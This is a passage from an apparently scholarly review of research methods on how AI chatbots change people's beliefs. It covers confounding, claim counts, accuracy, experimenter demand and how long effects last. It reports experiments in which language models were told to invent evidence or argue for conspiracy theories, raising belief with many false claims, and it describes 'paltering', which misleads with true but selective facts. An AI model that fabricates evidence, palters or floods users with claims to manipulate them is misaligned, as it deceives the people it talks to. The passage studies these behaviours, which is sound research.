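Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people who named the same theory and gave similar reasons. They can read all the text the AI received before its first message, and any differences between participants that this text doesn't reveal can't have influenced that message. With enough participants, carefully adjusting for the opening text could therefore make the first message a fairly good natural experiment. It would still be hard to separate the effects of the message's different features, since a message with a better rebuttal may also sound more confident.

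Researchers also need to adjust for the AI's instructions, as another analysis in the same paper shows. It pooled all eight conditions without accounting for which one each conversation came from, and appeals to harms and empathy were associated with slightly smaller falls in belief. Messages in the No Facts condition had many appeals to empathy and hardly any facts, so the lack of facts could have produced this association. The association was no longer clear in the mediation analysis, which compares conversations within the same condition.

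### Letting the prompts create the variation

Researchers can avoid confounding by participants if they use only the differences that their own random assignment created. Suppose the researcher in the invented study gives a random half of the conversations a prompt that adds 4 claims to each. The average rises from 9 claims to 13. Both halves contain the same mix of open-minded and closed-minded people, so belief falls by an average of 10 points in each:

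effect of one claim = (10 − 10) ÷ (13 − 9) = 0

This time the answer is correct.

Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar with their eight persuasion prompts. They calculated the average number of claims and the average opinion after the conversation for each prompt in each of four rounds of data collection. Prompts that produced more claims also changed opinions more (correlation 0.76), and each additional claim corresponded to 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the information prompt's 2.3-point advantage over the basic prompt would correspond to 7 or 8 extra claims.

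The interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, which is surprisingly wide for a study of 77,000 people, because there were only eight prompts. The information prompt consistently produced the most claims, so it has a large influence on the result.

Economists call a randomly assigned influence of this kind an instrumental variable. It gives the right effect per claim only if the prompts change opinions solely by changing the number of claims. Suppose the information prompt adds 8 claims that each shift opinions by 0.1 points, and also makes the AI sound like an expert, which shifts them by another 1.6 points. Dividing the total shift of 2.4 points by 8 claims gives 0.3 points per claim, three times the real effect.

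Another part of the same research suggests that the condition doesn't hold for every way of making an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict opinion change, and in some randomly chosen conversations it picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. For the open-source models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.3 points of persuasion. The researchers note that claims and persuasion rose together here as well, but at 0.30 points each, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The second model must have been selecting replies that were more persuasive for some other reason, perhaps because their facts were better chosen, and prompts could easily make replies more persuasive in ways like this too.

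Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between randomly assigned conditions, and 75% when they included only models that AI companies had tuned themselves. These conditions differed in the model, its training, its access to personal information and the prompt, so it is even less plausible that they affected persuasion only through the number of claims. The percentages also describe differences between conditions, not the share of persuasion that claims cause. If the AI had made 20 claims in every condition, the number of claims would explain none of the variation, even if the claims caused all of the persuasion.

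### Treating the text itself as the treatment

A prompt changes the whole conversation, but researchers often want to know the effect of one feature of it. Political scientists have developed methods for an easier version of this problem, in which researchers randomly assign each person a text to read.

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, gave people randomly chosen biographies of political candidates and used an algorithm to find features that affected how people rated them. Random assignment prevents readers' traits from confounding the result, but other features of the text still can. For example, biographies that mention military service may also describe older candidates. In later work, Fong and Grimmer show that researchers have to assume that each unmeasured feature either doesn't affect readers or is unrelated to the measured features. This assumption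 is hard to satisfy for debunking messages, where specific facts and named sources usually appear together.

In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) recommend developing codes on one part of the data and estimating effects on the rest. Suppose a researcher reads the most successful conversations, notices that many mention dates, and creates a code for dates. If she tests the code on the same conversations, she will probably find that dates "work", because the code came from those successes. The strategy scores in *Just the Facts* came from the same conversations as the mediation results. The researchers calculated the scores without using the belief ratings, which makes the problem less serious, but splitting the data would have removed it.

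Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, present a method for studying text written by a language model. As the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that determine what comes next, and these contain information about every feature of the text. Researchers can use them to adjust for features other than the one they are studying, without naming and coding each one. The method requires a model whose internal numbers researchers can inspect, which rules out GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. For example, if every message that names a source also gives a specific fact, no adjustment will show which one mattered.

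These methods don't transfer directly to live dialogue, because the AI writes each message for a particular person. But the draft replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to adapt them. The AI could write a dozen drafts at each turn and send one at random, instead of the most promising one. All the drafts would answer the same person at the same point in the conversation, so only chance would determine whether that person received a draft with more facts.

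### Asking for a rating after every message

Most studies measure belief only before and after the conversation, so researchers can't tell which message had an effect. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief after each of the AI's messages. GPT-5 argued with participants about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", usually for four turns. The researchers grouped 84 sequences of ratings by shape. Of these, 44 stayed nearly flat, while in the other 40, belief moved a lot early on and then drifted partly back.

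These ratings help with timing, since a fact in the third message can't explain a drop that came right after the first. They don't remove confounding, because the AI keeps adapting. Suppose our moon-landing believer drops from 80 to 60 after the first message and writes a friendly reply, and the AI then offers fewer facts. Her drop has influenced both the AI's second message and her later ratings. A researcher can compare her with other people who were at 60 by then, which gives a fairer estimate of the second message's effect. But the same adjustment removes the first message's effect, so it would give the wrong estimate for the whole conversation.

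Moore and colleagues also had a language model rate the AI's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. In the 32 conversations of their standard condition, more appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion (p = 0.048), while appeals to logic and emotion had no clear association with it. They found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, citing sources and experts was associated with more persuasion.

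Both findings could be right. An expert's verdict may persuade people when the question is whether a rod held up a flag, but irritate them when the question is whether social media makes them stupid. The two codes also cover somewhat different things. Another possibility is that the AI appealed to authority mostly when people resisted, in which case the negative association wouldn't show whether such appeals work. Researchers would have to assign the appeals at random to find out.

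### Designs from weakest to strongest

Assigning one strategy at random does not show whether its effect depends on the others. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) varied several factors at once in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They had 469 Americans argue with an AI about a political issue, and randomly decided whether each person argued for or against their own view, whether the AI debated them or discussed the issue collaboratively, and whether they could earn a bonus. When people argued against their own view, the collaborative AI narrowed the gap between their feelings about the two political sides more than the debating AI did. When they argued for their own view, the AI's style made no significant difference. An experiment with only one of these groups would have missed this contrast, although a significant result in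 one group and not the other is only weak evidence that the effects differ.

The following designs are ordered from weakest to strongest evidence that a particular strategy changes beliefs, assuming the coding is accurate enough to use.

1. Researchers code whole transcripts and correlate the strategies with belief change. The participant's personality and replies could produce the entire result.
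2. Researchers also ask for a rating after every message. They learn when belief moved, but the AI is still adapting to the participant.
3. Researchers code only the first message and adjust for everything the AI knew when it wrote it. Later reactions can't distort the result, but other features of the message can. The second path of a mediation analysis is at best this strong, even if the researchers assigned the conditions at random.
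4. Researchers compare average strategy use and average belief change across randomly assigned prompts. Participants' traits no longer matter, but the effect per claim is right only if the prompts work solely through claims.
5. Researchers randomly remove or add one ingredient and check the transcripts for anything else that changed. The effect of the instruction is secure, and a pair of opposite changes, such as No Facts and Just-the-Facts, narrows down the cause.
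6. Researchers vary two ingredients independently, for example by giving the AI facts or no facts and a warm or plain manner in all four combinations. They can then see whether warmth adds anything when the facts are already there.
7. At each turn, researchers randomly send one of two replies that differ in a single feature, after human coders have confirmed that everything else matches. The participant can't influence which version she gets, and no other feature of the reply can take the credit.

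## Whether facts persuade as reasons or by their number

Removing the facts from an AI's case weakens it more than removing the warmth, but this doesn't show how the facts persuade people. Someone who doubts the moon landings might weigh each claim, or she might skim thirty claims, check none, and assume that a case with so many facts must be right. Either way, she would change her mind only when the AI used facts.

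### Debaters against an AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants had live text chats with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. They rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Researchers instructed the AI to provide plenty of information, the approach that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments.

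The AI won every comparison, even though the researchers gave the humans a good chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a non-political chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
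|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to practise with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

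Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did more to reduce its advantage. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It was then about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI (2.8 to 5.5).

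The researchers assigned the constraint at random, so it clearly made the AI about 4 points less persuasive. It is less clear whether the missing claims caused the drop, because the constraint also shortened the messages and made people wait a minute and a half for each one. The researchers suggest that long, instant replies may give listeners less chance to think of objections.

Two of the participants' ratings also support the claims. Ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points under the constraint. The social ratings fell less, by 6.8 points for feeling understood and 6.4 for enjoyment. These ratings are weak evidence about causes, since people who have just changed their minds may then rate their partner's arguments as strong.

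The other evidence compares 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the gap in persuasiveness between humans and AI was no longer distinguishable from zero. These results concern opinions, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no such advantage for information when the outcome was an action such as signing a petition.

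The number of claims doesn't fully explain why the constrained AI only tied with the coached debaters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, and if that was a 54% increase, the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were each more persuasive, or the debaters had some other strength, or the constraint hurt the AI in ways unrelated to claims.

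### Whether the pattern fits the debunking studies

In the Concise condition of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues cut the AI's claims by a third, and belief still fell at least as far. This seems to contradict the idea that the number of claims matters so much. To check, we need to estimate how much less belief should fall when the AI makes a third fewer claims.

Suppose that the whole 4.2-point cost of the constraint came from the fall from 37 claims to 12, and that each halving of the number of claims costs the same amount. Then:

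predicted loss = 4.2 × log(claims before ÷ claims after) ÷ log(37 ÷ 12)

Under this formula, each halving of the number of claims lowers belief reduction by about 2.6 points. The two research groups count claims differently, but the formula uses only ratios, which stay the same if one method finds twice as many claims in every conversation. The table applies the formula to four comparisons from the debunking studies. A minus sign means less belief reduction than in the full dialogue.

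| Condition | Claims, full dialogue → this condition | Predicted difference (points) | Observed difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 26.2 → 17.7 | −1.5 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Just-the-Facts | 26.2 → 33.4 | +0.9 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| No Facts | 26.2 → 7.2 | −4.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Single message | 44.1 → 19.0 | −3.1 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |

Study 1 could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so a loss of 1.5 points was far too small for it to detect. The Concise result therefore doesn't refute the idea that the number of facts matters, but it doesn't support it either, because the observed difference went the other way and the predicted loss is right at the edge of the interval. Hackenburg and colleagues found a steeper rate of 0.30 points per claim when comparing prompts. At that rate, the loss would have been 2.6 points, which is outside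 the interval.

The single message is the closest match, but the intervals are wide enough to fit many other formulas, and the studies differ in topic, model and participants. The prediction for No Facts also depends on what counts as a claim. Counting only specific, checkable claims, which fell from 12.6 to 0.7, would raise the predicted loss from 4.8 points to 10.8, and the interval includes both.

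### Persuasion and accuracy

If people weighed the AI's claims carefully, we might expect false ones to persuade them less. Participants in the expert-persuader experiments showed little sign of noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

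The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation between groups, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. The researchers take this as a sign that claims persuade whether or not they are true. With only 13 groups, one or two could produce a difference that size, but we would expect such a difference if listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

Accuracy also tended to fall as persuasion rose in the earlier British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. Telling GPT-4.5 to use information made it more persuasive but cut the share of accurate claims from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.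 In the combinations of model, training and prompt that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

This could mean that false claims are especially persuasive, or that an AI that has to produce a huge number of claims eventually runs out of good ones and makes more mistakes. David Rand, who worked on the study, favours the second explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

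The data somewhat support his view. Conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. Training open-source models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them detectably more or less persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

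That last experiment isn't decisive, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Participants in the two versions heard nearly the same mixture of true and false claims. The experiment shows that the instruction didn't increase persuasion, but it didn't test how persuasive a conversation full of fabricated claims would be.

### An AI that argues for conspiracy theories

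Costello, Pelrine and colleagues created much larger differences in accuracy when a model argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The table compares three of their experiments. The model could invent evidence in two of them, and in the third the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
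|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to invent | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet the first two models were about as effective at promoting them as at debunking them. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as somewhat stronger than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale in the first experiment). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion is "truth-blind" from the listener's side, because people can't check claims mid-conversation.

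The one sign that the truth had an advantage was that debunking produced more very large changes: 16% of participants who heard the debunking moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory. It may be easier to persuade people that a false theory has some merit than to make a case strong enough to leave them sure of it.

The accuracy instruction made little difference to debunking but cut the effect of promoting conspiracies by about two thirds. Part of the drop came from the 15% of promotion conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect of the standard model, which could invent evidence.

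That remaining 64% shows how far true statements can mislead. A model could tell our participant, correctly, that NASA erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, but leave out that copies survive. Fact-checking claims one at a time won't catch this tactic, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call "paltering".

The missing 36% is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. The AI made about as many specific, checkable claims about the participant's theory with the accuracy instruction (12.0 per conversation) as without it (12.6). If only the number mattered, it should have been about equally persuasive in both cases. But the instruction ruled out inventing a leaked memo or a confession, which would be powerful evidence if it existed. The comparison is imperfect because the claim counts average over both sides of the argument and the two experiments recruited participants separately.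 The model may also have sounded less confident under the accuracy instruction.

A fourth experiment used four leading models of early 2026 and again allowed them to lie. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% false claims, Grok 4 by 20.9 points with 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89%. The models that lied more were not more persuasive, although these models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 was also told to raise belief, but it mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

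### Three ways that number could matter

The expert-persuader paper leaves open why more claims go with more persuasion, and mentions three possibilities.

Each claim may give the listener a little more reason to change her mind, so thirty would persuade her more than ten. This would be ordinary reasoning if the claims are separate pieces of evidence, but ten statements from the same report should count for little more than one.

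A longer list may also be more likely to contain the one claim that matters to her. If she doubts the landings only because of the flag, the rod may do all the work while everything about shadows and rocks does none. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being the right one for her. The chance that at least one of them hits is then:

chance of a hit = 1 − 0.95^(number of claims)

If each claim independently had a 5% chance of persuading someone, the chance that at least one would do so would be 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. Another 25 claims would raise it only to 96%. Costello and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for conspiracy beliefs, suggesting that the right counterevidence matters more than the volume.

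The number of facts may instead act as a cue. The listener sees a lot of evidence and takes that as a sign of a strong case, without considering its content.

The curve relating the number of claims to persuasion can't separate these possibilities. We would expect diminishing returns if the AI is searching for the right claim, if claims add up and the AI uses its best ones first, or if listeners are impressed by the number of claims but further claims stop impressing them after, say, the first twenty.

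Petty and Cacioppo studied this problem in 1984 by varying the number and quality of the arguments in a message, and how much the issue mattered to the reader. People with little at stake agreed more when there were more arguments, even if the arguments were weak. People with a personal stake responded to quality, and adding weak arguments could make them agree less. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the lesson that a persuader should offer substance to experts, and volume and repetition to people who aren't paying attention.

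Participants in AI dialogues could resemble either group. Believers in a conspiracy theory have chosen the topic and explained it in writing, which suggests that they care about it, while someone paid to discuss one of ten policy proposals may not. The number of facts could therefore act as a cue in political experiments and matter much less in debunking. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). This would be consistent with number acting as a cue, but people who know less also have more to learn from the facts.

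Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing the list of claims in certain ways. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the AI's effect.

| Change to the AI's case | Claims add up | One claim has to hit | Number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same claims in new words | Little change | Little change | Larger effect |
| Add true claims that have no bearing on the belief | Little change | Little change | Larger effect |
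| Replace strong claims with as many weak ones | Much smaller effect | Much smaller effect | Little change |
| Keep only the claim that answers her main reason | Smaller effect | Little change | Smaller effect |

The last row matters because the others mostly compare the cue with the two kinds of reasoning. An AI that already knows a participant's reasons could send only the best single rebuttal. If that rebuttal persuaded as well as thirty claims, the other twenty-nine would have added no persuasive effect.

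Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, came fairly close to varying the amount of evidence on its own. They showed 304 Americans short AI messages about factual claims and matters of opinion. Some messages contained one key fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while others contained at least two of each. The researchers also varied how confident the messages sounded. The detailed messages moved beliefs more, with the largest changes when the tone was neither hesitant nor emphatic.

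Unlike the correlation across 13 groups, this comparison is randomized. But the extra facts were relevant and brought more citations, statistics and length, so all three explanations predict that these messages will do better. Wu and colleagues could have tested whether the number of facts works as a cue by adding a version with irrelevant facts and the same number of citations.

The accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments roughly matches the table's third row. Under this instruction, the AI made about as many claims, but they were probably weaker, and it was less persuasive. This suggests that the number of claims isn't the only influence, though a cue could still explain part of the 64% of the effect that remained.

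### Reasoning from false evidence

Even if the claims persuade people through their content, philosophers and psychologists could reasonably disagree about whether someone is reasoning when they come to believe in a conspiracy because of a memo a chatbot invented.

One argument that even false facts can persuade as reasons is that we usually judge reasoning by how well a person uses the evidence she has. A juror who convicts because of a skilfully forged letter has made a mistake, but the forger is to blame. Participants in the conspiracy experiments behaved somewhat like that juror, since their beliefs shifted more when the AI could invent stronger evidence and shifted back when they learned it was false. After hearing the case for a theory, they read that the AI might have fabricated information, then talked with a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief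 fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. People persuaded only by the number of claims should have been harder to bring back, although distrust of the first AI, once they knew it might have lied, could also explain the drop.

The argument against counting persuasion by many facts as persuasion by reasons is that good reasoning includes asking whether the evidence is reliable. A juror who never asks where a piece of evidence came from isn't doing the job properly. If a process moves people about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones, and they hardly notice which claims are inaccurate, it deserves little credit when it happens to lead them to the truth.

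Much depends on whether participants could tell how reliable the AI was, and in most of these experiments they had no way to find out. They couldn't check from inside a chat window, for example, whether a memo existed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people can judge the AI's reliability. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

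When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48%. So people adjust their trust in an AI when they get feedback on its accuracy, but its arguments alone don't give them enough to judge whether it is reliable.

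That is hard to reconcile with the view that listeners reason well but receive bad information. People can work through a probability puzzle without outside sources, so a careful listener could in principle have caught the errors. The researchers defend their participants by noting that the puzzles were hard. Students in a pilot test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so the wrong answers were tempting and an argument for them would often have sounded like common sense.

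Jones and colleagues also found that people who were already very confident were easier to persuade of true answers than of false ones. True answers didn't have this advantage when the AI stated an answer without discussing it. Both results make sense if confident people tested the AI's reasons against what they knew, which people without that knowledge couldn't do.

Listeners therefore seem to respond to what a claim would show if it were true, but do little to check whether it is. Even judging a case by its number of claims can be sensible when facts take effort to collect. A debater who can cite only three facts after eight hours of research may well have a weak case. But an AI can produce 37 claims for either side in a few minutes, so the length of its list is very weak evidence of which side is right.

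## Checking the outcome: stated belief, lasting belief and action

Nearly all the evidence so far on the effects of facts, warmth and labels comes from ratings that participants gave just before and just after a conversation. If our believer in the moon-landing hoax goes from 80 to 60, she may have changed only the answer she gives researchers. Even if her belief did weaken, she may be back at 80 by next spring, or still share videos about the hoax. If an experiment shows that facts lowered her rating by 20 points, that finding may not apply to what she believes a year later or to what she does.

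### Ruling out false change

Selecting believers can produce a drop in belief without any persuasion. In the first experiment of their 2024 debunking study, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to rate 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. In the control group, average belief in these theories rose by 1.6 points, but ratings fell by 3.3 points for the theories that each person had initially rated above 50. Both figures come from the same people on the same day, so the fall was due only to selecting high ratings. Debunking studies need a control dialogue to account for this effect.

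Arguing for a hoax just before the first rating might make someone surer of it for a few minutes, so a later fall could be a return to normal. But in the Belief-First condition of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues collected the first rating before people explained their belief, and belief still fell by 10.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the baseline. If explaining had inflated the baseline group's first ratings, they should have been higher than the Belief-First group's, but they were 2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

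Narrow concessions, such as giving up only the point about the flag, can't explain much of the result either. Belief fell by 13.3 points when the rated statement left out participants' own evidence, and the 95% interval extends only to a drop 1.6 points smaller than the baseline's. The check on question order is less precise, and its interval extends to a drop 4.9 points smaller.

The 2024 data allow a further check without the AI-written statement. In 303 cases, the theory a participant named closely resembled one of the 15 standard ones. These participants had rated the researchers' fixed wording before anyone asked them to name or explain a theory. The dialogue lowered those ratings by 12.0 points more than the control dialogue did (7.5 to 16.6). The reduction was 16.8 points for the personalised statements in the whole sample, so the personalised wording may have added to the effect,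 but most of the effect remains without it.

Uneven dropout can also create a false difference if the people who leave are the ones who weren't persuaded. The full dialogue in Study 2 of *Just the Facts* lost 18 of its 354 participants, but its effect was still 12.5 points on the assumption that they hadn't changed their minds. An even harsher assumption is that the conversation backfired and sent all 18 from about 80 to 100:

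average fall = (336 × 14.6 − 18 × 20) ÷ 354 ≈ 12.8 points

The control group's ratings fell by only 1.4 points, so 18 people can't account for the difference. The same calculation would be much less reassuring for a study that lost nearly half its participants, as Boissin and colleagues' did.

### Telling researchers what they want to hear

A participant who spends eight minutes hearing why her theory is wrong, and is then asked to rate her belief in it again, can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. She may lower her rating to please them, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect.

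Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects by repeating five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants. They told randomly chosen participants what the researchers were trying to show. This information didn't change the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected didn't consistently change them. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence from economics, is similarly reassuring, concluding that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

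The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes another explanation for these results to a researcher named Sood, that people can't play along with a study they are barely reading. If that is right, the results may not reassure us about AI dialogues. A debunking dialogue requires much more attention than clicking through a survey, so participants have more chance to work out the study's purpose.

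Asking the same question before and after a conversation could make the study's purpose even more obvious, or lead people to stick to their first answer to look consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested these repeated-measures designs by varying the set-up of six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults. They recommend the designs for most experimental survey research. An influential 2021 study had already found that asking the outcome question beforehand makes the results much more precise without biasing them. But these were ordinary survey experiments, without a long conversation between the two ratings.

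In AI dialogues, researchers can test whether people lower their ratings mainly to be helpful by telling them what the AI is trying to do. If helpfulness were the main reason, knowing the aim should make people lower their ratings further. In the Overt condition of *Just the Facts*, where participants were told the aim, belief fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than in the baseline. The interval allows for a drop at most 2.5 points larger than the baseline's.

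Other experiments found that disclosure reduces persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The researchers varied only what participants learned about the chatbot, and hid this from the chatbot so that it couldn't adapt. Disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation also gave people some protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison likewise found that warning people of partisan bias reduced persuasion by 28%.

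These results count against the idea that participants simply wanted to please, but they don't rule out demand effects. The warnings disclosed the AI's goal, which may differ from the researchers' goal. Someone who reads a warning about persuasive chatbots might conclude that the researchers hope she will resist, and do so to please them. People who received no warning may have guessed the AI's goal anyway, in which case disclosing it added little information.

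*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* recommends bounding methods where doubt remains. A debunking study could use one by giving everyone the same dialogue, then telling a random half that the researchers expect ratings to fall and the other half that they expect them to rise. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much a wish to please the researchers can change them. A 2-point difference would be too small to explain most of the usual effect, while a 10-point difference would put the effect in doubt.

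### How long the change lasts

A rating that stays low for months is harder to attribute to politeness, since few people remember their earlier rating. Costello and colleagues recontacted participants in the first 2024 experiment after ten days and again after two months. Average belief at two months differed by 0.03 points from its level right after the conversation, with an interval of about 2.3 points either way. Even if the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up all went back to their old beliefs, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

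Changes in political opinion didn't last as well. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted British participants one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* asked 2,782 people again about the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

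Two other studies cover shorter periods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot pushed people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and the shifts were still present after 14 days. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version's effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

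| Study | Topic | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Almost all |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | British policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

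The political effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 39% of the effect survived each month, less than 1% would remain after five months (0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009), or about a tenth of a point. People instead kept 1.9 points, which suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. These figures come from different studies with different models and issues, and the longest follow-up wasn't preregistered, so they are only a rough guide to how the effects fade.

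The difference in persistence between changes in conspiracy beliefs and changes in political views may come from what happens after the conversation. Someone who learns that a rod held out the flag on the moon probably won't hear a rebuttal that week, while someone who has become more supportive of a tax proposal may hear the case against it on the evening news. Learning a fact can also settle a factual question, whereas people can keep weighing a policy's costs and benefits indefinitely. None of these studies followed both kinds of belief with the same procedure, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the topic.

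The persistence of a new belief is also weaker evidence of how people came to hold it than it seems. Costello and colleagues, following Petty and Cacioppo's theory, treat the two-month result as a sign of careful thought. But people can remember a conclusion long after accepting it on trust. A patient may avoid grapefruit for years because a doctor once said it interferes with her tablets, even if she never learned how.

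A belief change that fades doesn't show that people failed to think carefully either. A voter can weigh an argument carefully in March, then change her mind back in April after hearing a better one. By the same theory, the political changes should have lasted as well as the debunking did if participants in both had thought equally carefully about the facts. But unlike most participants in the debunking, the political participants met new arguments afterwards.

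In the expert-persuader study, for example, if the AI's long, instant replies left people less chance to think of objections, its effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders. At follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. But these estimates are uncertain, with ranges of about 3% to 26% for the AI and zero to about 26% for the humans, so the AI's effects could have faded faster, slower or at the same rate.

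A follow-up would reveal more if it tested why people hold the belief and how easily it changes, as well as whether they hold it. Researchers could ask our participant why she no longer thinks NASA staged the landings, then show her a new argument for the hoax. If she had taken in the chatbot's reasons, she should be able to give some of them, and according to Petty and Cacioppo she should be better able to resist the new argument. If she had only adopted the chatbot's verdict, she might have no reasons to offer against it.

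### Whether people learn to judge for themselves

People who take in the AI's reasoning might also get better at judging claims it never discussed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed these items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, they judged the same items again, and finally they judged new ones without help.

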